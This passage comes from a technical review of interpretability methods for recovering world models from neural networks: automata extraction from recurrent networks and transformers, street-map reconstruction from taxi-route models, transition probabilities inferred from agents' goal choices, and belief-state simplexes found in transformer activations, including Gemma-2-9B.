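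The first tests used the Tomita grammars, seven standard languages over the symbols 0 and 1 whose automata have at most five states. With one network trained on each grammar, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. The next tests used 54 networks trained on randomly generated automata of various sizes, and extraction returned the exact training automaton in 36 cases. For networks trained on ten-state automata over three letters, most extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the network on at least 99.8 per cent of random strings, including strings of 1,000 letters. Among the failures, one automaton grew to 155 states before the 30-second limit, and another search stopped at two states, which described the network poorly.

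A 1996 method that divides each dimension of the hidden vector into equal intervals did far worse on the ten-state languages. Even with only two intervals per dimension, a network with 50 hidden values has 2⁵⁰ possible regions. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states.

Another old approach is to cluster the hidden vectors and treat each cluster as a state. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) combines this with splitting in the style of Weiss and colleagues. A transducer is a finite-state machine that writes output as it reads, such as turning "run" and a tag for the third person singular into "runs". The team trained simple recurrent networks on such tasks, collected their hidden vectors, clustered them with k-means, and kept the most common transitions between clusters. If the same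 symbol led from one cluster to conflicting destinations often enough, they used a classifier to split that cluster.

A clustering method can only recover transitions that appear in its data, so Ginn and colleagues ran the networks on invented strings as well as the training strings. In their tests on inflection and pronunciation, leaving out the invented strings lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

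Across 22 languages, the transducers correctly inflected 38 to 99 per cent of unseen words, with a median of about 80 per cent. For converting spelling to pronunciation, the median accuracy across 15 languages was only 28 per cent. A letter's sound often depends on what follows it, as with the c in "cat" and "cent", but these networks read from left to right and had to choose each sound before reading the next letter.

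For Cebuano, the extracted transducer had 280 states and one written by a human expert had 30, yet both scored 86.5 per cent. A large extracted machine therefore does not show that the task is complicated. All of these scores measure how often the transducer's output is correct, not how often it agrees with its network. The team had also trained the networks with a penalty meant to make their states easier to separate. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can build transducers than that it would explain a network trained for some other purpose.

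### Extraction from transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates token by token, so it is less obvious what to partition. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, addressed this by training a recurrent network to match both the transformer's answers and its final internal representation. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to that network. The table shows some of their results, in percentages, with BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string and classifies it.

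| Strings to accept | Transformer correct | Stand-in agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "000" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Third Tomita grammar | 92.2 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Binary multiples of 5 | 51.4 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Parity | 50.1 | 49.9 | 99.6 |

The automaton was usually exact when the transformer had learned the language. The last column is hard to interpret for transformers that had not. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with 50 per cent, the score for random guessing, but an automaton that accepts every string will agree 70 per cent of the time with a transformer that accepts 70 per cent of the strings.

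The parity result is stranger because the automaton almost always agreed with the transformer, even though it was extracted from a stand-in that agreed with the transformer only half the time. The automaton must therefore have disagreed with the stand-in on about half of the strings. Possibly the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, and the extraction stopped at an automaton that did the same. The automaton would then describe the transformer accurately, but the method would have found it by accident.

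For languages that the transformers had not fully learned, the automata had around 30 states, although most of the target languages need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorised long patterns. The Cebuano transducer is a reason to be more cautious, and some of the extra states here could also come from the stand-in.

Adriaensen and Maene argue that the stand-in is unnecessary. They partitioned the transformer's own activations from just before the output layer. They also extended the method from automata to Moore machines, which label every state and so allow more outputs than yes or no. For the walker, the label could be the set of next tokens the network permits. These labels would separate both ends of the line from the middle before the learner tried any suffix.

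Their networks were tiny, with a single layer, and were trained on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. The tests used strings of 100 symbols and scored the last ten positions. Some of the tasks were much like the walker's, with moves left and right along a line of two or three squares. A move past the end leaves the walker in place. The figures below are percentages, averaged over three training runs.

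| Task | Training strings | Transformer correct | Machine agrees with transformer | Runs that returned the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 2 squares | all kinds | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Line of 3 squares | all kinds | 95.0 | 95.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | all kinds | 45.8 | 49.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Only ones | accepted only | 0 | 100 | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with a one | accepted only | 41.7 | 100 | 0 of 3 |

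In the last two rows, extraction worked as it should. The transformers were never trained on a rejected string and had not learned the dead end. The extracted machines also lack it, which makes them accurate models of the networks but not of the language.

The parity row shows the opposite. In two runs, extraction took less than a quarter of a second and returned the correct two-state machine, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. The machines predicted the transformers' answers well on short strings but no better than chance at the end of long ones. An analyst who inspected only the extracted machine would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned parity.

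Theoretical results give reason to expect errors on long strings. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) proved that an idealised transformer that stores numbers with fixed precision and attends only to earlier tokens can recognise exactly those languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The walker often returns to earlier positions, so no transformer of this kind can track it correctly on histories of every length. In their experiments, transformers trained on languages in this class made no errors on longer strings, while those trained on other languages always made some.

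Adriaensen and Maene's transformers could still be perfect on the two-square line. They used information about token positions, which the main theorem leaves out, and a test on sequences of 100 symbols cannot reveal a failure at 1,000. A finite automaton makes predictions for histories of any length, so anyone who extracts one from a transformer should state the lengths at which they checked it.

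### Models that write down each state

A transformer can avoid this limit by using chain of thought, which means writing intermediate results and reading them back. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to do this on three worlds with 60 states each. The simplest world is like the minute hand of a clock. Each input moves the hand by some number of minutes, and the model writes the new position after every move. The other two worlds have less regular rules for combining moves.

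The team tried to match each neuron to one of the automaton's 60 states. A neuron matched a state if it was active mainly when that state came next. They could match 90 per cent of neurons in the last layer, and 80 and 39 per cent in the two layers before it. They then compared the sets of active neurons for pairs of inputs. The sets were almost identical when both inputs led to the same state and hardly overlapped when they led to different ones.

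This is good evidence that the model contains the automaton, but it is a test rather than an extraction, because the analysts used the known transition rules to match neurons to states. Extraction would be easy here because the model outputs its state as a token. One could try all 3,600 combinations of previous state and input and record what the model outputs next.

The model also depends on what it has written. Replacing the latest written state with a false one reduced accuracy to 1.7 per cent, and training on examples with such errors raised it to 89.6 per cent. Models trained on up to 20 inputs still failed on longer sequences, with accuracy falling from 99 per cent at 20 inputs to 24 per cent at 24 and zero at 30. A table of all 3,600 transitions would be correct but would not predict either failure.

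### A street map from taxi routes

For a larger world, the analyst can supply the states and try to recover only the transitions. Vafa and colleagues did this in 2024 with their networks trained on taxi routes. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, followed by compass directions and an end token. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A full automaton has to track both the current intersection and the destination, which requires about 21 million states, too many for an observation table.

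The team sampled one route from the network for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. They began with a map that had all the real intersections and no streets, and traced each route on it:

1. If the map already has a street from the current intersection in the direction the route takes, follow it.
2. If not, check how many streets leave the intersection. If it has reached a fixed limit, abandon the route.
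3. If there is room and the real city has a street in that direction, add the real street and follow it.
4. If the real city has none, add a false street. It may lead to any intersection within a fixed distance, and the algorithm picks the one from which it can follow the rest of the route for longest.
5. Count the route as failed if it does not end at its destination.

These rules favour the network because routes that are possible in the real city add only real streets, and each false street is placed where it best helps the rest of the route work. Intersections were limited to four or eight streets, and streets to half a mile or a mile in length.

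Even so, the maps contained streets that could not exist. Some left an intersection heading north-west but ended to the east of it, and others would have needed flyovers over the streets in between. When the team ran the algorithm on correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

For the network trained on random walks, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes on a map with at most four streets per intersection and half a mile per street. Only about a fifth of the routes were impossible in the real city, so some possible routes failed too. This can happen only if false streets have already used up the four streets allowed at an intersection. The map therefore depends partly on the order in which the algorithm processes the routes, and it contains some errors that the network did not make.

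The length of the routes may also have contributed to the maps' incoherence. Vafa and colleagues report 1,584,549 directions for these 6,400 routes, or about 250 each, but they trained the network only on routes with fewer than 100. Length was not the only cause, however. When they drew origins and destinations in the same way as for the training data, more than 95 per cent of routes were possible, but the maps were still incoherent.

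To see whether this mattered in practice, the team created detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as in their Othello test. They made sure that a route to the destination still existed. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid at each detour probability.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
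| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

A network that found almost perfect routes without detours failed about a third of the time when one turn in a hundred was changed. But the random-walk network, whose map had the impossible streets described above, hardly got worse until most turns were detours. A map with many errors is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network will navigate, because the map combines every error from thousands of long routes, while a single trip is affected only by the errors on its own route.

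### Noisy answers, large worlds and rare strings

L* treats every answer as correct. Suppose a walker network usually gives R a probability of about 0.33 at position 3, but gives it 0.009 after one unusual history. With a threshold of 0.01, L* gives that history its own row and makes it a new state. L* must then extend the new state by every token, which can reveal more anomalies. Weiss and colleagues found that extraction from some networks would run for a long time and produce more than 30,000 states, so they set time limits and kept the last automaton L* had proposed.

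Weighted automata avoid turning probabilities into yes or no. In the form that Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, describes, each token has a matrix, and the weight of a history is a product:

weight(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ) = α A(x₁) A(x₂) … A(xₖ) β

Here α is a row vector of starting weights and β is a column vector of final weights. For the walker, α has all its weight on position 1, every entry of β is 1, and the matrix A(R) holds the probability of moving right from each position. The history "R, R, L" then has weight 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/18, which is its probability under a perfect network. With a real network, the analyst still has to choose a tolerance for merging histories.

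A finite-state model can be impractically large even if the network answers every query correctly. Ten independent walkers, each on its own line of five positions, have 5¹⁰ joint states, almost ten million, and L* needs at least one table row for each. A person would describe the same world with ten counters, one per walker, but a finite automaton can't express that a state consists of separate parts. Finite automata therefore suit small worlds and become unmanageable for boards, maps and collections of objects.

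Some worlds are not finite automata. Recognising balanced brackets, for example, requires remembering how many are open, and that number has no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on brackets mixed with letters, using strings nested up to 11 deep. With each counterexample, L* added one more level of nesting, and the automata reached a depth of eight within 400 seconds. They matched the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. With random testing instead of the partition search, the automata reached only two or three levels and matched the networks on 87 and 94 per cent.

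Such an automaton does not show that the pattern continues. The analyst has to notice that each successive automaton differs by one level and guess the rule. In this case, the guess would have been slightly wrong about the network. One of the last counterexamples for the first network was an unbalanced string that it accepted, even though it classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

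Rare errors of this kind can make extraction fail. Weiss and colleagues trained another network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no errors in 400 seconds. But as L* revised its automaton to match the network's mistakes, the automaton grew to 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance when the extraction ran out of time.

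## How to recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices

The street-map reconstruction took the intersections as given and recovered only the streets. Similarly, in the procedure of Richens and colleagues, the analyst starts with the environment's states and actions and infers from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

### Agents, goals and regret

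The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition probability P_ss′(a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues assume that these probabilities never change and that an agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the current state and has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

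A goal-conditioned agent's policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action. In the simplest goals, a certain state or action must occur now, at the next step or eventually. An analyst can chain these goals in order, and can join several chains with "or" so that completing any one chain is enough. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. Richens and colleagues bound it with a failure rate δ, and require that for every goal up to depth n:

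P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 48 per cent of the time. According to the theorem, the policy of any such agent determines every transition probability, up to an error that depends on δ and n. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

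### Finding the switch

Suppose a robot stands at a door that sometimes sticks, and we want to know how likely it is to open when the robot pushes it. We offer the robot a choice of two goals:

- Push now, then make 50 attempts at the door and get it open at most k times.
- Wait now, then make 50 attempts at the door and get it open more than k times.

The robot returns to the door after each attempt and has no time limit. Its first action shows only which goal it has picked.

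If the door opens with probability p, the number of openings X in 50 attempts follows a binomial distribution. The best possible agent therefore achieves the first goal with probability P(X ≤ k) and the second with probability P(X > k). For p = 0.7, the choice looks like this:

| k | P(at most k openings) | P(more than k openings) | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.32 | 0.68 | more than k |
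| 34 | 0.43 | 0.57 | more than k |
| 35 | 0.55 | 0.45 | at most k |
| 36 | 0.67 | 0.33 | at most k |

An analyst who does not know p can find it from the point where the robot switches:

1. Choose a state s, an action a, an outcome s′, a second action b to signal the other goal, and a number of attempts N.
2. Offer the choice for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record the agent's first action each time.
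3. Stop at the first k for which the agent picks "at most k", and call it k*.
4. Estimate the probability as p̂ = (k* − ½)/N.
5. Repeat for every combination of state, action and outcome.

With N = 50 and a switch at 35, the estimate is 34.5/50 = 0.69. An optimal agent would switch at 35 for any true probability between about 0.689 and 0.709, so k*/N, which gives 0.70, would be slightly better centred in that range.

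Richens and colleagues note that a binary search over k is much faster. With 50 attempts, it needs about six questions per transition, or about 12,000 for all 2,000 transitions in a world with 20 states and five actions. This shortcut is safest if the agent switches only once as k rises.

### How close the estimate must be

The bound in the theorem is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

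where n is the goal depth. Making N attempts takes a depth of 2N + 1, because each attempt has two sub-goals and the first action adds one. (The proof of this bound uses k*/N as the estimate, without subtracting the half.) For a door with p = 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Attempts | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.205 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
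| 5,000 | 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.020 |

An agent with a high failure rate can therefore reveal accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough. Even with δ = 0.9, the robot may pick the worse goal only when that goal is at least a tenth as likely to succeed as the better one. With 50 attempts, it must then switch somewhere between 31 and 39, so the bound in the table is looser than necessary. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

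Rare transitions are harder to recover. As p approaches zero, the error bound shrinks more slowly than p, so the error can be many times larger than p. An agent with limited depth may encode almost no information about an event that happens once in 10,000 attempts and still meet the condition.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on randomly generated worlds with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of 11 levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, but the extraction procedure used only the agent's choices. The table shows the mean error of the extracted probabilities. The last column is a rough estimate of the error in the agent's own probabilities, assuming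 that the agent tried every action equally often in every state and that each action had five equally likely outcomes.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 | Agent's own table (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

Every agent had the worst possible regret, δ = 1, on some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the probabilities extracted from any agent would be accurate. They were still fairly accurate for the agents with the most experience, which suggests that low average regret can be enough for accurate extraction.

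Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 100 it hardly fell. By then it was close to the error we would expect in the agent's own table. The procedure was apparently recovering what the agent had learned about the world, including its mistakes. But the researchers had built that table into the agent, so the experiment does not show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

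### Agents that plan one step ahead

The bound is trivial for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could improve on it. A myopic agent is optimal for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, and they show that its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

For example, suppose a robot can press either of two buttons to turn on a lamp at the next step. If both work 10 per cent of the time, or both work 90 per cent of the time, either choice is optimal, so the robot's choice cannot distinguish the two cases. It shows only that the chosen button is at least as likely to work as the other. The deeper goals yield numerical estimates because they compare how often a transition occurs with a given count, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each count for a given transition probability p.

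### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents sample their actions from a distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided δ is below ½. To estimate a transition probability, the analyst finds the largest k at which the agent is at least as likely to pick "more than k" as "at most k", and divides that k by the number of attempts.

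The limit on δ is needed because a robot that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would succeed half the time for any k and p, so it would meet the condition with δ = ½ without revealing anything about the door. The error bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. For an optimal agent, 50 attempts and p = 0.7, it is about 0.11 instead of 0.065. An analyst who sees only the actions, not their probabilities, must also repeat each question to learn which action is more likely.

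Cifuentes then drops the assumption that the agent can see the state. The same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the door and push it, and will succeed as often as one that walks straight there. Only the agent's first decision matters, and that decision depends on p.

This result relies on stating the goals in terms of the real states, so a blind robot can achieve a goal without finding out. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, an optimal robot in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know p, and nobody could recover p from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions can be recovered from agents that pursue goals about observations, and notes that rewarding speed might also make the result fail.

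A third extension uses simpler goals. In the theorem's formal language, the goal "exactly 35 openings in 50 attempts" is a list of more than two trillion chains joined by "or", one for each order the openings could occur in. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two chains are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. The analyst asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, and varies the length of one run. The simplified procedure in the experiments also worked this way.

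These goals are easy to write down but almost impossible to achieve. A door that opens with probability 0.7 will open 50 times in a row less than once in 50 million tries. An agent could hardly learn by trial and error whether this is more likely than 15 failures in a row, so agents without a built-in model may rarely meet the condition on such goals.

### Uneven competence

The most direct criticism of the theorem is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose deterministic policy depends only on the goal and the current state cannot satisfy any fixed δ below 1 at every depth, because at some depth it will fall short on at least one goal.

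This result does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the depth in advance and use only about n goals for each transition in their proof. It also does not cover agents with memory, even though many of these goals require memory. For example, a robot that must wait once at the door and then push it cannot choose both actions from the current state alone.

Lu and colleagues' second result is a bigger problem for extraction. If an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same choices would be competent. A robot that switches at 20 openings out of 50 may be a good agent with a door that opens 40 per cent of the time, or a poor one with a door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The analyst cannot determine which from the robot's choices alone, and so needs separate evidence of competence before treating the extracted probabilities as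 facts about the environment.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes. For an optimal agent and 50 attempts, the error is at most about 0.01. But with δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the bound stays above 0.03 no matter how deep the goals are, while the original bound continues to shrink with depth. Neighbouring counts are almost equally likely near the peak of the distribution, so a slightly imperfect agent can switch its choice at a wider range of values of r.

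Their filter also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, because it certifies a transition only if the true value lies in the range inferred from the agent's choices. It can therefore audit an agent in a simulator but cannot discover unknown dynamics. In their tests, the certified estimates were more accurate than the rest, partly because the filter selects estimates that agree with the true values. A more informative test used a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably reached a key and a door that the researchers had placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they sent it to objects at uncertified ones.

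An analyst can also allow for uneven competence by letting the agent break the regret bound on some tasks. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) proves that the analyst can still recover a partial model, which covers only afforded actions, meaning those that reliably have their intended effect in a given state. If the agent's success rate falls more than 0.1 below the best possible on fewer than 10 per cent of tasks, then at depth 100 an estimate has at most a 1.5 per cent chance of being off by more than about 0.16.

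The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This seems unlikely here, because the questions about one door differ only in k, and a robot that is wrong about the door will get several neighbouring questions wrong. The team's robotics experiments do not test the extraction, because they prompt a language model to predict the outcomes of actions directly.

### Using an agent's value estimates

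Choices reveal only which option an agent prefers. Many agents also compute Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover transition probabilities from these numbers. (Richens is again a co-author.) If the Q-values are exact, they satisfy an equation for each goal g:

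Q(s, a, g) = sum over s′ of P_ss′(a) × [ r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ]

Here r is the reward for reaching s′, V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Normally an agent learns Q while P stays fixed. P-learning, the team's method, holds Q fixed and adjusts a candidate P until the equation holds as closely as possible.

One goal is often too few to identify the transition probabilities P. In a maze, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so you cannot tell from the Q-values which of them an action leads to. Each extra goal adds an equation that P must satisfy. If outcomes are random, identifying P generally takes as many goals as there are states, but if every action has a fixed outcome, one goal is enough for almost any reward function.

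In practice, a few goals were enough to extract an accurate model. The team trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. P-learning depends on how the values of successive states relate to each other, so it can identify the right next state even when the values are wrong overall.

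In another task, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill. The team trained one agent on positions and another on velocities, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents may have learned the same mistakes, or P-learning may have introduced the same error into both models.

This method suits agents trained for a single goal in a continuous world, which the 2025 theorem does not cover. But the analyst needs the Q-values and the reward function as well as the agent's choices.

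### What the recovered probabilities describe

All of these methods recover dynamics over states that the experimenter has chosen. The goals refer to those states too, so the agent's choices can't show whether it divides the world differently. Suppose the door opens 90 per cent of the time when the robot's battery is full and 50 per cent when it is low, but the experimenter's states record only the robot's location. The procedure will still return a single probability for the door, even though no single probability is correct, and it will not distinguish a robot that tracks its battery perfectly from one that doesn't track it at all.

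The analyst can at least check the estimates for consistency. The procedure estimates each outcome's probability separately, but the probabilities for all outcomes of one action should add up to about 1. If they do not, the agent's choices do not fit any single transition table over those states.

We can read the probabilities as the agent's own model, rather than the environment's, only if we assume that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. The same error bound then applies. This reading suits extraction better, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so the result cannot be evidence that it does.

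The agent may not plan with the recovered probabilities, even if they are correct. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. In an extreme case, an agent could look up its first action in a stored table and then act at random. If the table listed the better goal for every transition and every k, this agent would do as well as possible on all the goals the procedure uses. The analyst would then recover accurate probabilities, even though the agent never predicts what will happen next.

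Such an agent would fail many other goals, like reaching a particular state at the next step, so it does not meet the theorem's full condition. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so storing an answer to each would be impractical, and an agent competent at all of them would probably have to calculate its answers. But the procedure uses only a small set of questions, and passing them is much weaker evidence that an agent calculates its answers.

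The method also depends on giving the agent an explicit goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that in theorems of this kind, the analyst recovers the world model by changing the task the agent receives and observing how its policy changes. An agent that has to infer its task from experience has no such input to change, and the information about the world would have to be in its memory.

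In the simulated arm experiment, the agent's Q-values contained information that the agent did not fully use. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the model extracted from those Q-values, and these policies were nearly optimal at reaching a target velocity, even though the original agent had trained only on positions. Planning for velocities required an outside procedure to extract the dynamics and a separate planner to use them.

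## How to look for hidden states in activations without labels

An analyst who cannot name the states a network uses can still work out from the theory of prediction what shape they should form in the activations. Searching for that shape requires no labelled histories, but it does require other assumptions.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The walker's moves determine its position, so a perfect predictor can always compute the state exactly. In most data, however, the history leaves the state uncertain. The standard model is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and determines the probability of each visible symbol. The best a predictor can do is track its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history.

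Suppose a machine has two hidden settings, A and B, and shows a 0 or a 1 at every step. In A it shows 1 with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it keeps its setting with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Write η(i) for the current belief in state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) for the probability that the machine, starting in i, shows x and moves to j. After symbol x, the new belief is

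η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i) Tᵢⱼ(x) / P(x)

where P(x) is the sum of the numerators over all j, which is also the probability the predictor gave to x. If the observer starts undecided and sees a 1, the numerator for A is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.37. The numerator for B is 0.13, so the belief in A becomes 0.37/0.50, or 0.74.

| Symbol seen | Numerator for A | Numerator for B | P(x) | New belief in A | New belief in B |
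|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.106 | 0.644 | 0.835 | 0.165 |
| 0 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.299 | 0.547 | 0.453 |

The belief in A stays below about 0.87 no matter how many 1s appear in a row, because the machine may have just switched. Each further 1 still raises the belief slightly, so two hidden states produce infinitely many belief states, and a finite automaton cannot have a separate state for each one.

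A belief also contains more than the next-symbol probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a process that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "0, 1" knows that the random bit comes next. One who sees "1, 0" cannot tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both observers give probability 1/2 to a 1, but they have different beliefs about where they are in the cycle, and they need those beliefs to predict the symbol after that.

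A belief about which of k states is correct consists of k probabilities that add up to 1. The possible beliefs form a line segment for two states and a triangle for three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. In general, the possible beliefs form a simplex, a shape with k corners and k − 1 dimensions.

### A fractal in a small transformer

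Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and three symbols to test whether this geometry appears inside a network. For this process, each observed symbol maps the whole triangle of beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Repeating the update produces copies within copies, so the beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal.

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. At the last layer it had 64 dimensions, and linear regression found a two-dimensional plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

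The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in held-out data when Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to only 20 per cent of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

A second process produced two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol probabilities. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but a regression on all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. Searching only one layer could therefore miss a belief state represented across several.

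These experiments are tests in the sense used so far, because the regression needed the correct belief for every input. Shai and colleagues computed those beliefs from a process they had written themselves, which nobody can do for English.

A language model would also have to track many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief over all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to hold 95 per cent of the activations' variation fell to about ten, with a separate subspace for each process. Larger networks, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. An analyst who expects the same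 of a language model can look for many small simplexes instead of a single large one.

### A search that drops the labels

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, carries out such a search. It starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, whose training minimises

‖x − zD‖² + λ R(z)

where x is an activation, D is the dictionary, which lists one direction per feature, z says how active each feature is, and R(z) penalises using many features at once. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. The other steps group the features and look for a simplex in each group. No step needs a candidate world model, but each relies on an assumption.

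| Step | Procedure for the language model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find features | Take a published autoencoder with 16,384 features, about 68 of them active on an average token | Sparsity: each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions |
| Group them | Sort the features into 512 groups, and separately into 768, so that the directions in each group lie near a low-dimensional subspace | The number of groups, and that each feature belongs to one hidden variable |
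| Fit a shape | Fit simplexes with two to seven corners to each group's part of the activations, and choose the number beyond which extra corners help little | Simplex shape, with few hidden states |
| Test it | Check whether a point's place in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single feature does | The hidden variable affects the next token |

The fitting step uses AANet, a neural network that places the corners of the simplex and describes each activation as a weighted mix of them. These weights are the activation's barycentric coordinates. If the simplex represents a belief, they are the probabilities of the hidden states. Because AANet's maps are nonlinear, it can bend a cloud of points to fit a simplex, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the network being studied uses one.

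The last step guards against what Levinson calls a tiling artifact. Suppose three features respond to legal, medical and sports text. Their activations could fit a triangle well even if the network never represents a mixture of the three. The coordinates should predict the next token better than the best single feature if the network does represent a mixture, and no better if it doesn't.

Levinson first tried the pipeline on a small transformer trained on five independent processes of the same kinds as in the factored-representation study. The task was deliberately hard, and the transformer predicted the next of 432 possible tokens correctly only 7.1 per cent of the time. When the pipeline used six groups, five matched one process each and the sixth was noise. On held-out data, a linear map from each matched group to the true beliefs about its process's hidden state had an R² between 0.31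 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.61.

Those figures come from the best of many settings for the autoencoder and the number of groups. If "best" meant closest to the true beliefs, the labels still influenced the result through the choice of settings. An analyst working on a language model has no such labels for choosing settings.

### Thirteen candidates in Gemma

Levinson then applied the pipeline to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 features each, passed the geometric screening. Eleven had three corners and two had four. For comparison, Levinson sorted the features into random groups with the same distribution of sizes, and three of these passed.

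For each group, the predictive test used the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most. Levinson fitted one linear model to predict a token's log-probability from the coordinates and others to predict it from each single feature, then counted how often the coordinates predicted it better. Five groups passed, either on samples near the corners or on samples in the interior, where a mixture should matter most.

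| Group | Features | Coordinates win near corners | Coordinates win in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
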